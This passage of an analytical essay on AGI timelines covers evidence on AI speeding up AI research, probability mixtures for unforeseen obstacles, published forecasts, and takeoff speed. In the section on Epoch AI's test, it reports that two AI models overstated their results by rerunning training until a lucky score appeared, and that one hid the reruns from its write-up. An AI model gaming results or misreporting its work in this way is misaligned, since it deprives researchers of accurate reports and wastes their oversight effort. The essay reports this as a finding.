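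A randomised experiment would be better evidence, and METR ran a small one for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It gave participants eight hours to speed up a program for training models, and randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, a model from earlier in the year. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The experiment compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure the whole benefit of using AI, and it covers a single task with an obvious score.

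### Did computing power hold Anthropic back?

METR is confident that the computing power used for training didn't start growing faster, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks this rules out the strictest version of the argument about scarce experiments, in which research can go only as fast as its scarcest input. Extra labour would then have made little difference, but progress roughly doubled.

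But training is only one use of computing power. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Allowing for this extra computing power cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

If Tadepalli is right, Davidson's argument is much weaker, because Anthropic would have doubled its speed by adding both labour and chips. Anthropic knows how much computing power its experiments used, but the public doesn't.

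Even Davidson thinks a shortage of computing power could start to matter later, and that progress may depend on algorithms that appear only at larger scales. He considers an intelligence explosion more likely than he did before METR's report, but far from inevitable. If progress doesn't keep accelerating, he still expects full automation of AI research to make it two to three times as fast. An obstacle that would otherwise take 30 years to overcome would then take 10 to 15.

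METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this view, which changed several times during the investigation. The forecast also covers only a year, while the obstacle in question could last until 2050.

### When AI has to have the idea

Speeding up routine work may not help much if an obstacle needs a new idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether AI could come up with one. The researchers picked Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself using its own earlier mistakes. They then asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen that method, to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

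Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. After Owen and Bye adjusted for the slowdown, the figure fell to 15%, and that gain apparently came from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

Both models also reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs until a useless method got a lucky score. Fable 5 wrote that some of its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), while Sol left the reruns out of its write-up. If people have to check everything an AI reports about its research, they lose much of the time it saves them.

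GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out later, and their training data probably included the human method, but they still couldn't match the original result. So AI had trouble both coming up with good ideas and carrying them out.

This is only one task, and a rather unfair one, because the researchers compared the models with an idea that had already succeeded. Many human researchers would also fail to invent something as good on the same budget. But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) found similar weaknesses using two unpublished research questions. AI agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

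Inside the companies, too, most of the important ideas still come from people. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said their main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

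AI's usefulness also varies a lot between tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor a training run without help, but only 25% of assignments to write code for the systems that run finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends suggest. He finds that the gap is growing. This gap is a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat test scores as a measure of research ability, though it doesn't explain away the faster progress that METR found.

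### Old problems in mathematics

AI has done far better at removing obstacles in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians have wondered since the 1930s whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. Genewein and colleagues list an AI proof that a fluid pushed by an outside force can blow up. AI also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which is about the kinds of problem that quantum computers can solve enormously faster than ordinary ones. That proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's models generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, and many of those are also in Lean.

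These results make it harder to argue that a problem will last for decades because it already has. Catastrophic forgetting, for example, has been known since 1989, but the blow-up question is much older. Such problems may have lasted only because people hadn't tried the right combination of ideas.

However, checking a proof is much easier than testing a new way to build AI. If an AI has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, it can make 300 independent attempts at once. At least one will succeed about 95% of the time, and a computer can discard the failures. If each attempt at an engineering problem needed a company's largest computer cluster for a month, 300 attempts would take 25 years.

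Engineering results are also noisy, whereas a proof stays right or wrong no matter how often someone checks it. A useless training method can look good if someone reruns the experiment often enough, as happened in Epoch AI's test, and a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

Some engineering is more like a proof than a fusion reactor, because engineers can test it quickly. For example, AI moved Bun, a programming tool with 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Programmers can test that sort of work by running the program.

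### Which obstacles would AI shorten?

AI labour should help most with problems that a computer can test easily, especially if there are many of them. If AGI needs 2,000 independent fixes that each take a team a year, a company with enough AI workers could do them all at once, within a year. Tomasik's picture of AGI as a huge software project would then be a much weaker reason to expect a long delay. But if each fix depends on the one before, even AI that works ten times as fast as people would need 200 years.

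Shortages of chips and electricity are different, because somebody still has to build the factories and power stations. AI can find algorithms that need fewer chips, but if Erdil is right, finding the best ones takes a lot of chips.

An obstacle may also prevent AI from helping to remove it. If AI lacks the judgement to tell a promising idea from a bad one, a million copies will share the same weakness. People would first have to improve that judgement enough for AI to be useful. The results from Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues therefore matter more for long delays than the faster progress at Anthropic, most of which came from AI helping people who already had good judgement.

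Finally, some experiments are slow however clever the researcher is. If solving a problem takes ten consecutive full-scale training runs of three months each, it will take at least two and a half years, which is a serious delay but much less than decades. If testing each improvement instead requires an AI to finish a two-year project, ten rounds will take twenty years, unless AI can find a quicker test.

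## How should obstacles that nobody has foreseen enter a forecast?

Nobody can estimate how long an unidentified problem will take to solve, but a forecaster can still allow for one. The simplest way is to make two forecasts, one assuming no unexpected obstacles and one assuming a serious one, and average them, weighted by how likely the obstacle seems. Statisticians call the result a mixture.

Forecasters need to allow for unforeseen obstacles because so many of them extrapolate trends. Sarma and colleagues point out that extrapolation assumes a trend will continue, so it can't predict a plateau or a breakthrough.

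### Two forecasts in one

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI has a hazard rate of 0.15 a year if there is no obstacle, which means about a 14% chance of arriving in any year if it hasn't arrived before. The chance of still having no AGI after *t* years is e^(−0.15*t*), which falls to 50% after 4.6 years and to about 3% after 24 years. For a forecast made in December 2026, that is the summer of 2031 and the end of 2050.

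The forecast can also include a 20% chance, *q*, that an unforeseen obstacle blocks AGI completely until researchers solve it. The delay averages 30 years and follows an exponential distribution, so short delays are more common than long ones. Half of these obstacles would last less than 21 years, and more than a quarter would last less than ten. Once researchers solve the obstacle, the hazard rate of 0.15 applies.

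If there is an obstacle, AGI could still be missing after *t* years because researchers are stuck, which has a probability of e^(−*t*/30), or because they have solved the problem but not yet built AGI. Adding the two probabilities gives:

chance of no AGI, given an obstacle = 1.286 × e^(−*t*/30) − 0.286 × e^(−0.15*t*)

After 24 years, researchers are still stuck in 45% of cases, and in another 12% they have solved the problem without reaching AGI. That makes 57%. The full forecast combines this with the 2.7% chance of such a long wait if there is no obstacle:

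0.8 × 2.7% + 0.2 × 57% ≈ 14%

The same calculation for other dates gives a median wait of 6.2 years, in early 2033. The possible obstacle raises the median by less than two years but makes a wait beyond 2050 five times as likely. The average wait nearly doubles, from 6.7 years to 12.7, because a 20% chance of a delay averaging 30 years adds six years.

| Chance of an obstacle | Median wait | Chance of no AGI after 24 years |
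|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 5% | 4.9 years | 5% |
| 20% | 6.2 years | 14% |
| 40% | 9.2 years | 24% |

This forecaster would have to think an obstacle 87% likely for their median to move past 2050. Someone can therefore take the argument from engineering obstacles quite seriously and still expect AGI in the early 2030s. For the same reason, a forecaster who publishes only a median leaves out most of what they think about obstacles.

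### Ten years without AGI

The estimated chance of an unforeseen obstacle should rise as years pass without AGI. In an example with 1,000 possible futures, 200 contain an obstacle. After ten years, AGI has still not arrived in about 172 of those 200 and about 179 of the other 800. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the chance that there was an obstacle is 172 out of 351, or 49%, up from 20% at the start.

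In some of those futures researchers have already solved the problem, so the chance that they are still stuck is lower, at 41%. Even so, the median remaining wait has risen from 6.2 years at the start to 9.4 years. Without the possibility of an obstacle, it would have stayed at 4.6 years, because a constant hazard rate does not depend on how long people have already waited.

The hazard rate for the whole forecast therefore falls with time. It starts at 0.12 a year, since there is a 20% chance that AGI is blocked, and falls to about 0.09 after ten years and 0.06 after twenty.

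Ten years without AGI could also mean that the original hazard rate was too high. Suppose the forecaster initially thought that rates of 0.15 and 0.05 were equally likely. The chance of an obstacle would then rise from 20% to only 35%, because a low hazard rate would also explain the wait. People who were very confident that AGI was close should change their minds most if it does not arrive.

### Obstacles already in the trend

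AI researchers have run into obstacles before, and the trends that forecasters extrapolate include the resulting delays. OpenAI made little progress in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, for example, so the trend in its models' overall ability already reflects that stall.

Suppose the length of tasks that AI can handle doubled ten times in ten years, even though researchers were stuck for two of those years. The measured pace of one doubling a year already includes those two years, so a forecaster who extrapolates it and then adds two years per decade for obstacles counts the same delays twice.

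To avoid this, *q* should cover only obstacles that the record leaves out, such as one that lasts much longer than any so far, or one that affects abilities the trend doesn't measure. A short record is weak evidence about rare events. If decades-long obstacles occurred at random about once every fifty years, a trend that started in 2019 would have almost a 90% chance of containing none.

It can be hard to tell which obstacles a trend already reflects. Brendan Halstead, of the AI Futures Project, thinks fully automated programming may have to wait for improvements in "epistemics and alignment", roughly AI's grasp of what is true and its willingness to do what people intend. According to the AI Futures Project, he says weaknesses in these areas have already made AI less useful to programmers, so the trend in its usefulness should already reflect them. But these weaknesses could hold AI back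 more in future if its technical skill improves faster than its honesty and judgement and can't make up for the gap. A forecaster would then have good reason to add some delay, though less than for an entirely new obstacle.

### Surprises in the other direction

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander describes what he calls the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, the mistake of thinking that because a forecast of AGI might be wrong, one can go on believing nothing strange will happen soon. Forecasts can be wrong in either direction, and Cotra's Biological Anchors underestimated how fast AI would improve.

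The mixture can include good surprises too. Suppose there is also a 20% chance of a shortcut that doubles the hazard rate to 0.30, which leaves a 60% chance that nothing unexpected happens. This partly offsets the obstacle's effect on the median, lowering it from 6.2 years to 5.3, but the chance of no AGI after 24 years stays at about 13%. A shortcut can save only the few years that people would otherwise have waited, whereas an obstacle can add decades.

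Recent AI progress has mostly surprised forecasters by being faster than they expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that a forecaster would have done pretty well by expecting what these leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to eighteen months.

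Eighteen months of fast progress is good evidence that forecasters shouldn't automatically move their dates later to be safe. It's much weaker evidence about long-lasting obstacles, since a long stall can still follow. Fusion researchers made rapid progress for more than twenty years and still didn't get a power station.

### Choosing the probability

No formula gives the right value of *q*. The history of other technologies shows that delays of decades happen, but not how often. A forecaster can at least make the question precise by specifying the milestone and the length of the delay. In the example above, a 20% chance of an obstacle that lasts 30 years on average means about a 10% chance of one that lasts more than 20 years. The second probability may be easier to judge.

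New evidence should then change *q* according to how much more or less likely it is with an obstacle than without one. A 20% chance of an obstacle is odds of 1 to 4. If a result is twice as likely without an obstacle as with one, the odds fall to 1 to 8 and *q* falls to 11%. If the result is equally likely either way, *q* shouldn't change, however impressive the result.

METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed and foresaw no bottleneck in the next year, but this gives only limited reason to lower *q*. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it. Investigators in 2026 also couldn't detect an obstacle that appears only when AI is close to AGI.

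Tadepalli (2026) makes a related objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. People with long timelines mostly expect obstacles to arise after AI has learned to do AI research, for instance because developers can't collect enough data about other kinds of work. METR studied only the automation of AI research. Faster progress there is about as likely whether or not a later obstacle exists, so it shouldn't change the minds of people who expect one.

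That seems mostly right but slightly overstated. If AI makes researchers much faster, they should also solve some later problems sooner, so METR's findings could reduce the expected delay even if they don't change *q*.

Some evidence, however, supports raising *q*. Naam looked at the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time in the company's own research. That length grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. Such slow growth is more likely if AI lacks something that benchmarks don't measure. The increase in *q* should be small, because the agents were still improving at real work and four months is a short time.

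A forecaster who sees no sign of an obstacle should still give some weight to informed people who do. Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that anyone with a narrow forecast must think it very unlikely that their equally well-informed colleagues see the matter more clearly. For example, a forecaster who estimates *q* at 5%, but gives a quarter of the weight to colleagues who say 50%, gets a combined estimate of about 16%.

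### How one group allows for its own mistakes

The AI Futures Project publishes its model's results and its forecasters' adjustments to them, so outsiders can see how much the forecasters allow for things the model leaves out. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than all its human programmers. Their forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so the dates don't account for government or voluntary slowdowns.

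The simplest version of their model uses three numbers. Kokotajlo's best guesses were that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times the programmers' unaided speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

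The full model also accounts for AI speeding up its own development. It combines three methods, which each extrapolate one trend, either the speed-up in coding, AI companies' revenue or METR's time horizon. The methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But because all three assume that a current trend will continue, one serious obstacle could make them all wrong. The forecasters also chose many inputs by judgement, and they admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

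Lifland set his own dates later than the model's to allow for unknown limitations and mistakes. He had done the same with an earlier model, which gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone, a superhuman coder. His own median was 2030, and in August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He made a smaller adjustment this time because the forecasters had tested the new model more thoroughly. He also thought a shortage of good training data could cause a delay that the model doesn't account for separately.

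Halstead thought the model was too confident, partly because of "unknown unknowns". He cut its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The second cut roughly doubles the chance that the Automated Coder comes after January 2035.

Halstead didn't use the mixture above, but we can use it to estimate the probability of an unforeseen obstacle that his adjustments imply. If such an obstacle would certainly last beyond 2035, cutting 90% to 80% implies a probability of about 11%, because 0.9 × 0.89 is about 0.8. Cutting 70% to 60% implies about 14%.

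The three forecasters ended up with very different tails:

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

With a constant hazard rate, reaching a 90% chance of AGI takes 3.3 times as long as reaching a 50% chance. Kokotajlo's forecast has a similar ratio, about 3, while Halstead's is about 10 and Lifland's is 13. Lifland's median is only about two years later than Kokotajlo's, but his 90% date is forty years later.

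Halstead's hazard rate also falls over time, as in the mixture. His probabilities imply a rate of about 0.22 a year in 2029, 0.14 between 2030 and 2035, and 0.05 between 2035 and 2050. So if the Automated Coder hasn't arrived by 2035, he would expect something to be seriously wrong.

### Three months later

The next big surprise was in the other direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's findings that AI progress at Anthropic in November was about 1.7 times as fast as in the past. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

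The forecasters then kept the old model but discarded every simulated future that didn't match the new estimate. In the futures that remained, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. They define such a researcher as an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

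The earlier example raised the chance of an obstacle from 20% to 49% by discarding futures that didn't match the evidence. This method can only choose among the futures that the model contains, so if none of them includes a decades-long obstacle, no evidence will make the model predict one. When a model gives an event less than a 4% chance and the event happens, the model may well be wrong. The forecasters looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion.

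All of the forecasters, including Lifland, now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give between a 35% and a 65% chance that AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030. If Lifland's new forecast is right, his earlier allowance for unknown errors made his dates for a superhuman coder less accurate, because an AI that can replace every researcher can surely write code.

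Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. Some forecasts have moved a lot. In April, AI Futures Project reported that Lifland's median for an Automated Coder had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. A forecast that changes by years within months needs wide margins of error in both directions.

### A median of 2038

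Ord's own forecast for transformative AI is much broader. He defines this as AI that could take over the world if its goals were misaligned with people's, and that has doubled the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years, with a 10% probability on each side.

Ord compares this with Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026, which had a median of 2030. Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that AI would match top experts by 2028, his most likely year, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord also divides the forecast by American presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for later.

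The two medians are eight years apart, but both forecasts have far more probability on late dates than a constant hazard rate would give. With the same medians and a constant rate, Kokotajlo would have given AGI a 90% chance of arriving by about 2039, and Ord by about 2066. Either of them could have reached a long tail by thinking about obstacles, or just by being unsure how hard AGI is, since a mixture of high and low hazard rates has a long tail.

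In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ord gave reasons for expecting a longer wait. Progress could be explosive if AI improves mainly through many small changes that researchers can test, because AI could make those changes itself. But progress may instead depend on rare creative ideas, which AI hadn't yet shown it could produce. He also thinks an extremely intelligent AI might start its career like a brilliant graduate, able to do any entry-level job but without the experience to run a large company. Getting that experience could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Many copies could share what they learn, but they would still have to wait for the events they need to learn from.

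Ord still said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. He thinks the best short answer to when it will arrive is "We don't know". That is a fair description of a forecast that runs from 2029 to the next century, but it leaves out a lot of useful information, such as whether the chance of arrival within five years is 20% or 2%.

### What Hassabis and Legg are forecasting

Google DeepMind's founders have given shorter and narrower forecasts. Demis Hassabis's October forecast of two to three years points to 2028 or 2029. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he had said five to ten years in December 2025, and by May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030 or possibly sooner. He also acknowledged that he had chosen some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. This is a reason to be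 careful about treating his public statements as exact forecasts, though it doesn't mean he was insincere.

Hassabis's standard for AGI is very demanding, since it requires all the cognitive abilities people have. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes him in January 2026 including the ability to invent a new theory of physics or a new genre of art. Hassabis also included physical intelligence, the kind athletes have, and said robots were still far from it. Marcus shares that definition but doesn't expect AGI before 2030.

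Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, forecasts an easier milestone he calls "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he puts full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

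In September 2026, Legg was still comfortable with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and said it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

These numbers refer to different milestones, so comparing them directly can mislead. AI that can do practically every cognitive task a person can is closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, his gap of three to six years would put full AGI between 2031 and 2034. An unforeseen obstacle could easily appear between the two, even if Legg is right about 2028. Ord's milestone differs from both because it requires AI to have already changed the pace of science.

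### Planning without a date

Ord thinks people who accept a broad forecast often draw the wrong lesson from it. A government minister who hears that experts don't know when transformative AI will arrive may feel free to pick the most convenient date. Ord compares this to a town beside a volcano that some experts say could erupt within a year and others say will take ten years or more. The mayor should prepare an evacuation plan in case it erupts soon, and also start the years-long work of building earthworks to divert the lava. Waiting for the experts to agree would also be a mistake, because they may not agree until the eruption has started.

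He recommends giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, since that's when people would be least prepared. He thinks governments, universities and charities give it far too little. But some people who work on AI safety may have gone too far and be planning only for AI to arrive soon.

His example of a longer project is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. If its arrival would make the book useless, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. Under Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026, which had a median four years away, the book would lose more than half.

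In the mixture with a 20% chance of an obstacle, a project that takes five years has a 57% chance of finishing before AGI, compared with 47% in the forecast without one. For a project that takes twenty years, the chance more than triples, from 5% to 17%. Unforeseen obstacles therefore matter much more to someone who wants to found a field of research than to someone writing a book. In 2009, Ord helped start Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to donate much of their income, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members.

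These calculations leave out some advantages of working sooner. Ord thinks fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than will later, so each person's work may do more good, and this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. Overall, he guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after they account for the possible arrival of transformative AI.

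If transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2035, other companies may lead the field by then, China may have a strong chip industry of its own, and the United States will have had at least one new president. Ord therefore advises people not to tie long-term plans too closely to the companies and politicians that are powerful now. He also advises them to avoid predictions that will discredit them if nothing dramatic happens for years. He told Wiblin that a European AI project might be pointless if transformative AI is two years away, but could be the most important thing to work on if it is ten years away.

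Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners decide in advance which events would make them reconsider. One example is an AI completing a several-week software project without human help. Claude Fable 5.2 arguably met that test when it built its operating system, so planners who had adopted the test would already be revising their assumptions.

Ord thinks people should specialise rather than each prepare for every possible date, because some are better suited to urgent work and others to building institutions that take a decade to mature. He asks funders and career advisers to check that the work as a whole covers both early and late arrival of AGI.

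## Would obstacles make the transition to AGI slower or more sudden?

Obstacles that delay AGI by twenty years can let AI improve gradually during that time, or keep it stuck for nineteen years before it improves all at once. The delay is much more useful to governments and companies if progress is gradual, because they can watch what AI does to jobs, research and security, and learn from mistakes while the mistakes are small. If progress is sudden, they get very little practice.

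People also mean different things by a slow takeoff. According to AI Impacts, a research group, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls it slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Tom Davidson's report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), measures how long AI takes to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of it.

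### A late AGI can arrive gradually or suddenly

Suppose AGI would take people 30 years of research without AI's help. If AI can't help with research until the very end, AGI still takes 30 years. If AI starts doubling the speed of research after ten years, the remaining 20 years of work take ten, and AGI arrives after 20 years.

The forum post *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* argues that, at any given level of difficulty, AGI would arrive sooner if progress were gradual. Gradual progress produces useful AI earlier, which attracts money and speeds up research. But someone who thinks every improvement is hard can consistently expect AGI to come both late and gradually.

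The conclusion also depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. One commenter notes that a forecaster could instead assume AI reaches the halfway point on the same date in both cases. The gradual path could then reach AGI later, because the second half of the sudden path is so quick. A forecaster can't work out the speed of takeoff from the date AGI arrives alone, or vice versa.

### Many obstacles that fall one by one

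Tomasik used to expect one AI to become superintelligent very quickly, mostly because he respected Eliezer Yudkowsky's opinion and hadn't thought much about the details. In early 2014 a friend pointed out that a human-level mind would need a lot of computing power. After more reading, Tomasik came to expect a "soft" takeoff, in which AI changes society gradually and many groups have access to it.

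His main reason is that science nearly always moves in small steps. He guesses that even when humans evolved from other primates, no child was vastly more intelligent than its parents. He also found as a programmer that data usually matters more than the choice of algorithm, and the amount of data a system can use depends on hardware, which tends to improve steadily. Even a perfect algorithm would depend on hardware. Mathematicians have already described an ideal general intelligence, called AIXI, but running it would take an astronomical amount of computation, so engineers would have to use approximations and improve them bit by bit.

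Tomasik also doubts that one small group could get far ahead. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who argues that a project needing specialists in many fields can't stay small. J. Storrs Hall adds that an AI trying to become a world power by improving itself would have to outpace the whole world economy. In his view, it would do better to specialise and sell its services, as people do.

This view fits the argument that AGI needs thousands of separate solutions, since no single solution would make much difference. Genewein and colleagues also attribute the growing efficiency of AI algorithms largely to many small improvements. The transformer is a serious counterexample if Gundlach and colleagues are right that it accounts for most of the efficiency gain. But ChatGPT came out more than five years after the original transformer paper, so even that improvement reached the public gradually.

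Even if researchers solve problems at a steady rate, takeoff can be rapid, because most jobs need several abilities at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI requires solving 1,000 problems, researchers solve 100 a year, and each job depends on ten of them, chosen at random. After five years researchers have solved half the problems, but AI can do only about 0.1% of jobs completely (0.5¹⁰). After nine years it can do 35%, and after ten it can do them all. Going from 20% to 100% takes about a year and a half.

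Real jobs would change less abruptly, because AI can take over part of a job while a person does the rest. But that often requires reorganising the work, which Davidson says typically takes decades. If AI improves faster than firms can reorganise, many may hardly use it until it can do a whole job.

### One missing idea while chips pile up

AGI may instead depend on one idea that nobody has had yet. Companies would keep buying chips for other purposes, so by the time somebody found the idea, there would already be enough hardware to run AGI on a large scale. There would then quickly be many copies of the first AGI. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines its title term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before the software does.

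The overhang could be very large. By Erdil's estimate of the brain's computation, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 were equivalent to about four million people. If that capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, it will be equivalent to about 38 billion people by the end of 2034, more than four times the world's population. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right that a brain does at least 100,000 times as much computation as Erdil estimates, the same chips will be equivalent to at most 380,000 people, which would still be a lot of researchers to gain in one year.

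The longer the idea takes to find, the more hardware will be available when it is found. Sandberg and Carl Shulman made the related argument in a 2010 talk that an explosion of progress caused by AI would probably be slower and more predictable if it happened early than if it happened late. Sandberg summarised the talk in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

But a long stall would also discourage investors, so chip supply might not keep growing 2.5-fold a year. If spending stayed flat and the amount of computation a dollar buys grew 1.4-fold a year, companies would be buying about 29 times as much computation per year after ten years, so there would still be an overhang, though a smaller one.

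### Byrnes's brain in a basement

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, takes the idea of a sudden breakthrough much further. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he predicts that language models will never become superintelligent, meaning far better than people at practically everything. He expects researchers to find a different, much more efficient kind of AI that learns the way the brain does.

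Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar units. He thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The algorithm has to be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome. Yet people have used it to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about how the cortex works, but nobody has turned one into a program that can do what the cortex does.

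Byrnes guesses that training such an AI would take less than a thousandth of the computation used for the language models of 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training computation is about 2 × 10²² operations, which ten H100 chips could do in a little over three weeks. A small company or university could easily afford that.

Byrnes also thinks very little research would separate the first impressive version from superintelligence, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. *AI 2027* puts the same work at millions of person-years. Byrnes expects the gap to last at most two years, and possibly no time at all if a single training run crosses it. This could happen without AI improving itself, though self-improvement could make it even faster.

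The estimate is so low because Byrnes thinks researchers would do most of the work before the method attracted much attention. Language models became useful quickly by imitating human text, but he thinks that also limits how far they can go. Brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games. Few people would pay attention to it until it could do something that language models couldn't. By then, he thinks, researchers would have solved nearly every problem that could keep it from superintelligence.

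He says the new method will probably arrive 5 to 25 years after 2025, between 2030 and 2050. Superintelligence could therefore be more than two decades away and still come with hardly any warning.

### Would a new method really arrive so suddenly?

A commenter on Byrnes's post argues that researchers would first build a weaker version of the new method, which they could make useful earlier by combining it with language models or having it imitate people more. They could also run an inefficient version on a huge cluster. The commenter expects that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone will have used far more chips to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

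The commenter adds that a simple idea can take years to develop. A 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, but researchers needed many years to bring them to their current ability. Programs also took years to pass through the range of human ability in chess and Go. The commenter estimates that going from the level of a skilled human player to far above the best one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation.

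A company that already uses all its chips can't easily get 300 times as many, but a team that started with ten would need only 3,000, far fewer than AI companies already have in their clusters. An overhang can therefore give people some warning by making an inefficient version work sooner, and then let researchers scale it up very quickly.

Byrnes replies to the general argument for gradual progress by asking what obstacle would let the new method do impressive work but keep it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of effort. He can't think of one, but there are some candidates in the history of AI. Language models were impressive for years while researchers worked on their reliability, memory and judgement, and few people had predicted which of these would take longest.

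Byrnes also had to explain why nobody has found such a valuable idea already. He compared it to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that had resisted proof for well over a century even though the solution might turn out to be elegant. A proof made with AI settled it in November 2026. This counts against his expectation that language models would be no more than ordinary research tools, like Google, in the search for the new method. They may be more useful than that, so the idea could come sooner than he thinks.

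He admits that his numbers are mostly guesses, and they depend on the claim that the core of intelligence is simple. The commenter's objections make a transition from nothing to superintelligence in weeks look unlikely. A transition of one or two years is easier to believe, especially with so many chips already in use.

### When only the last tasks are left

An obstacle might also affect only a small part of what people do. AI would then be powerful and widespread for years before it was fully general.

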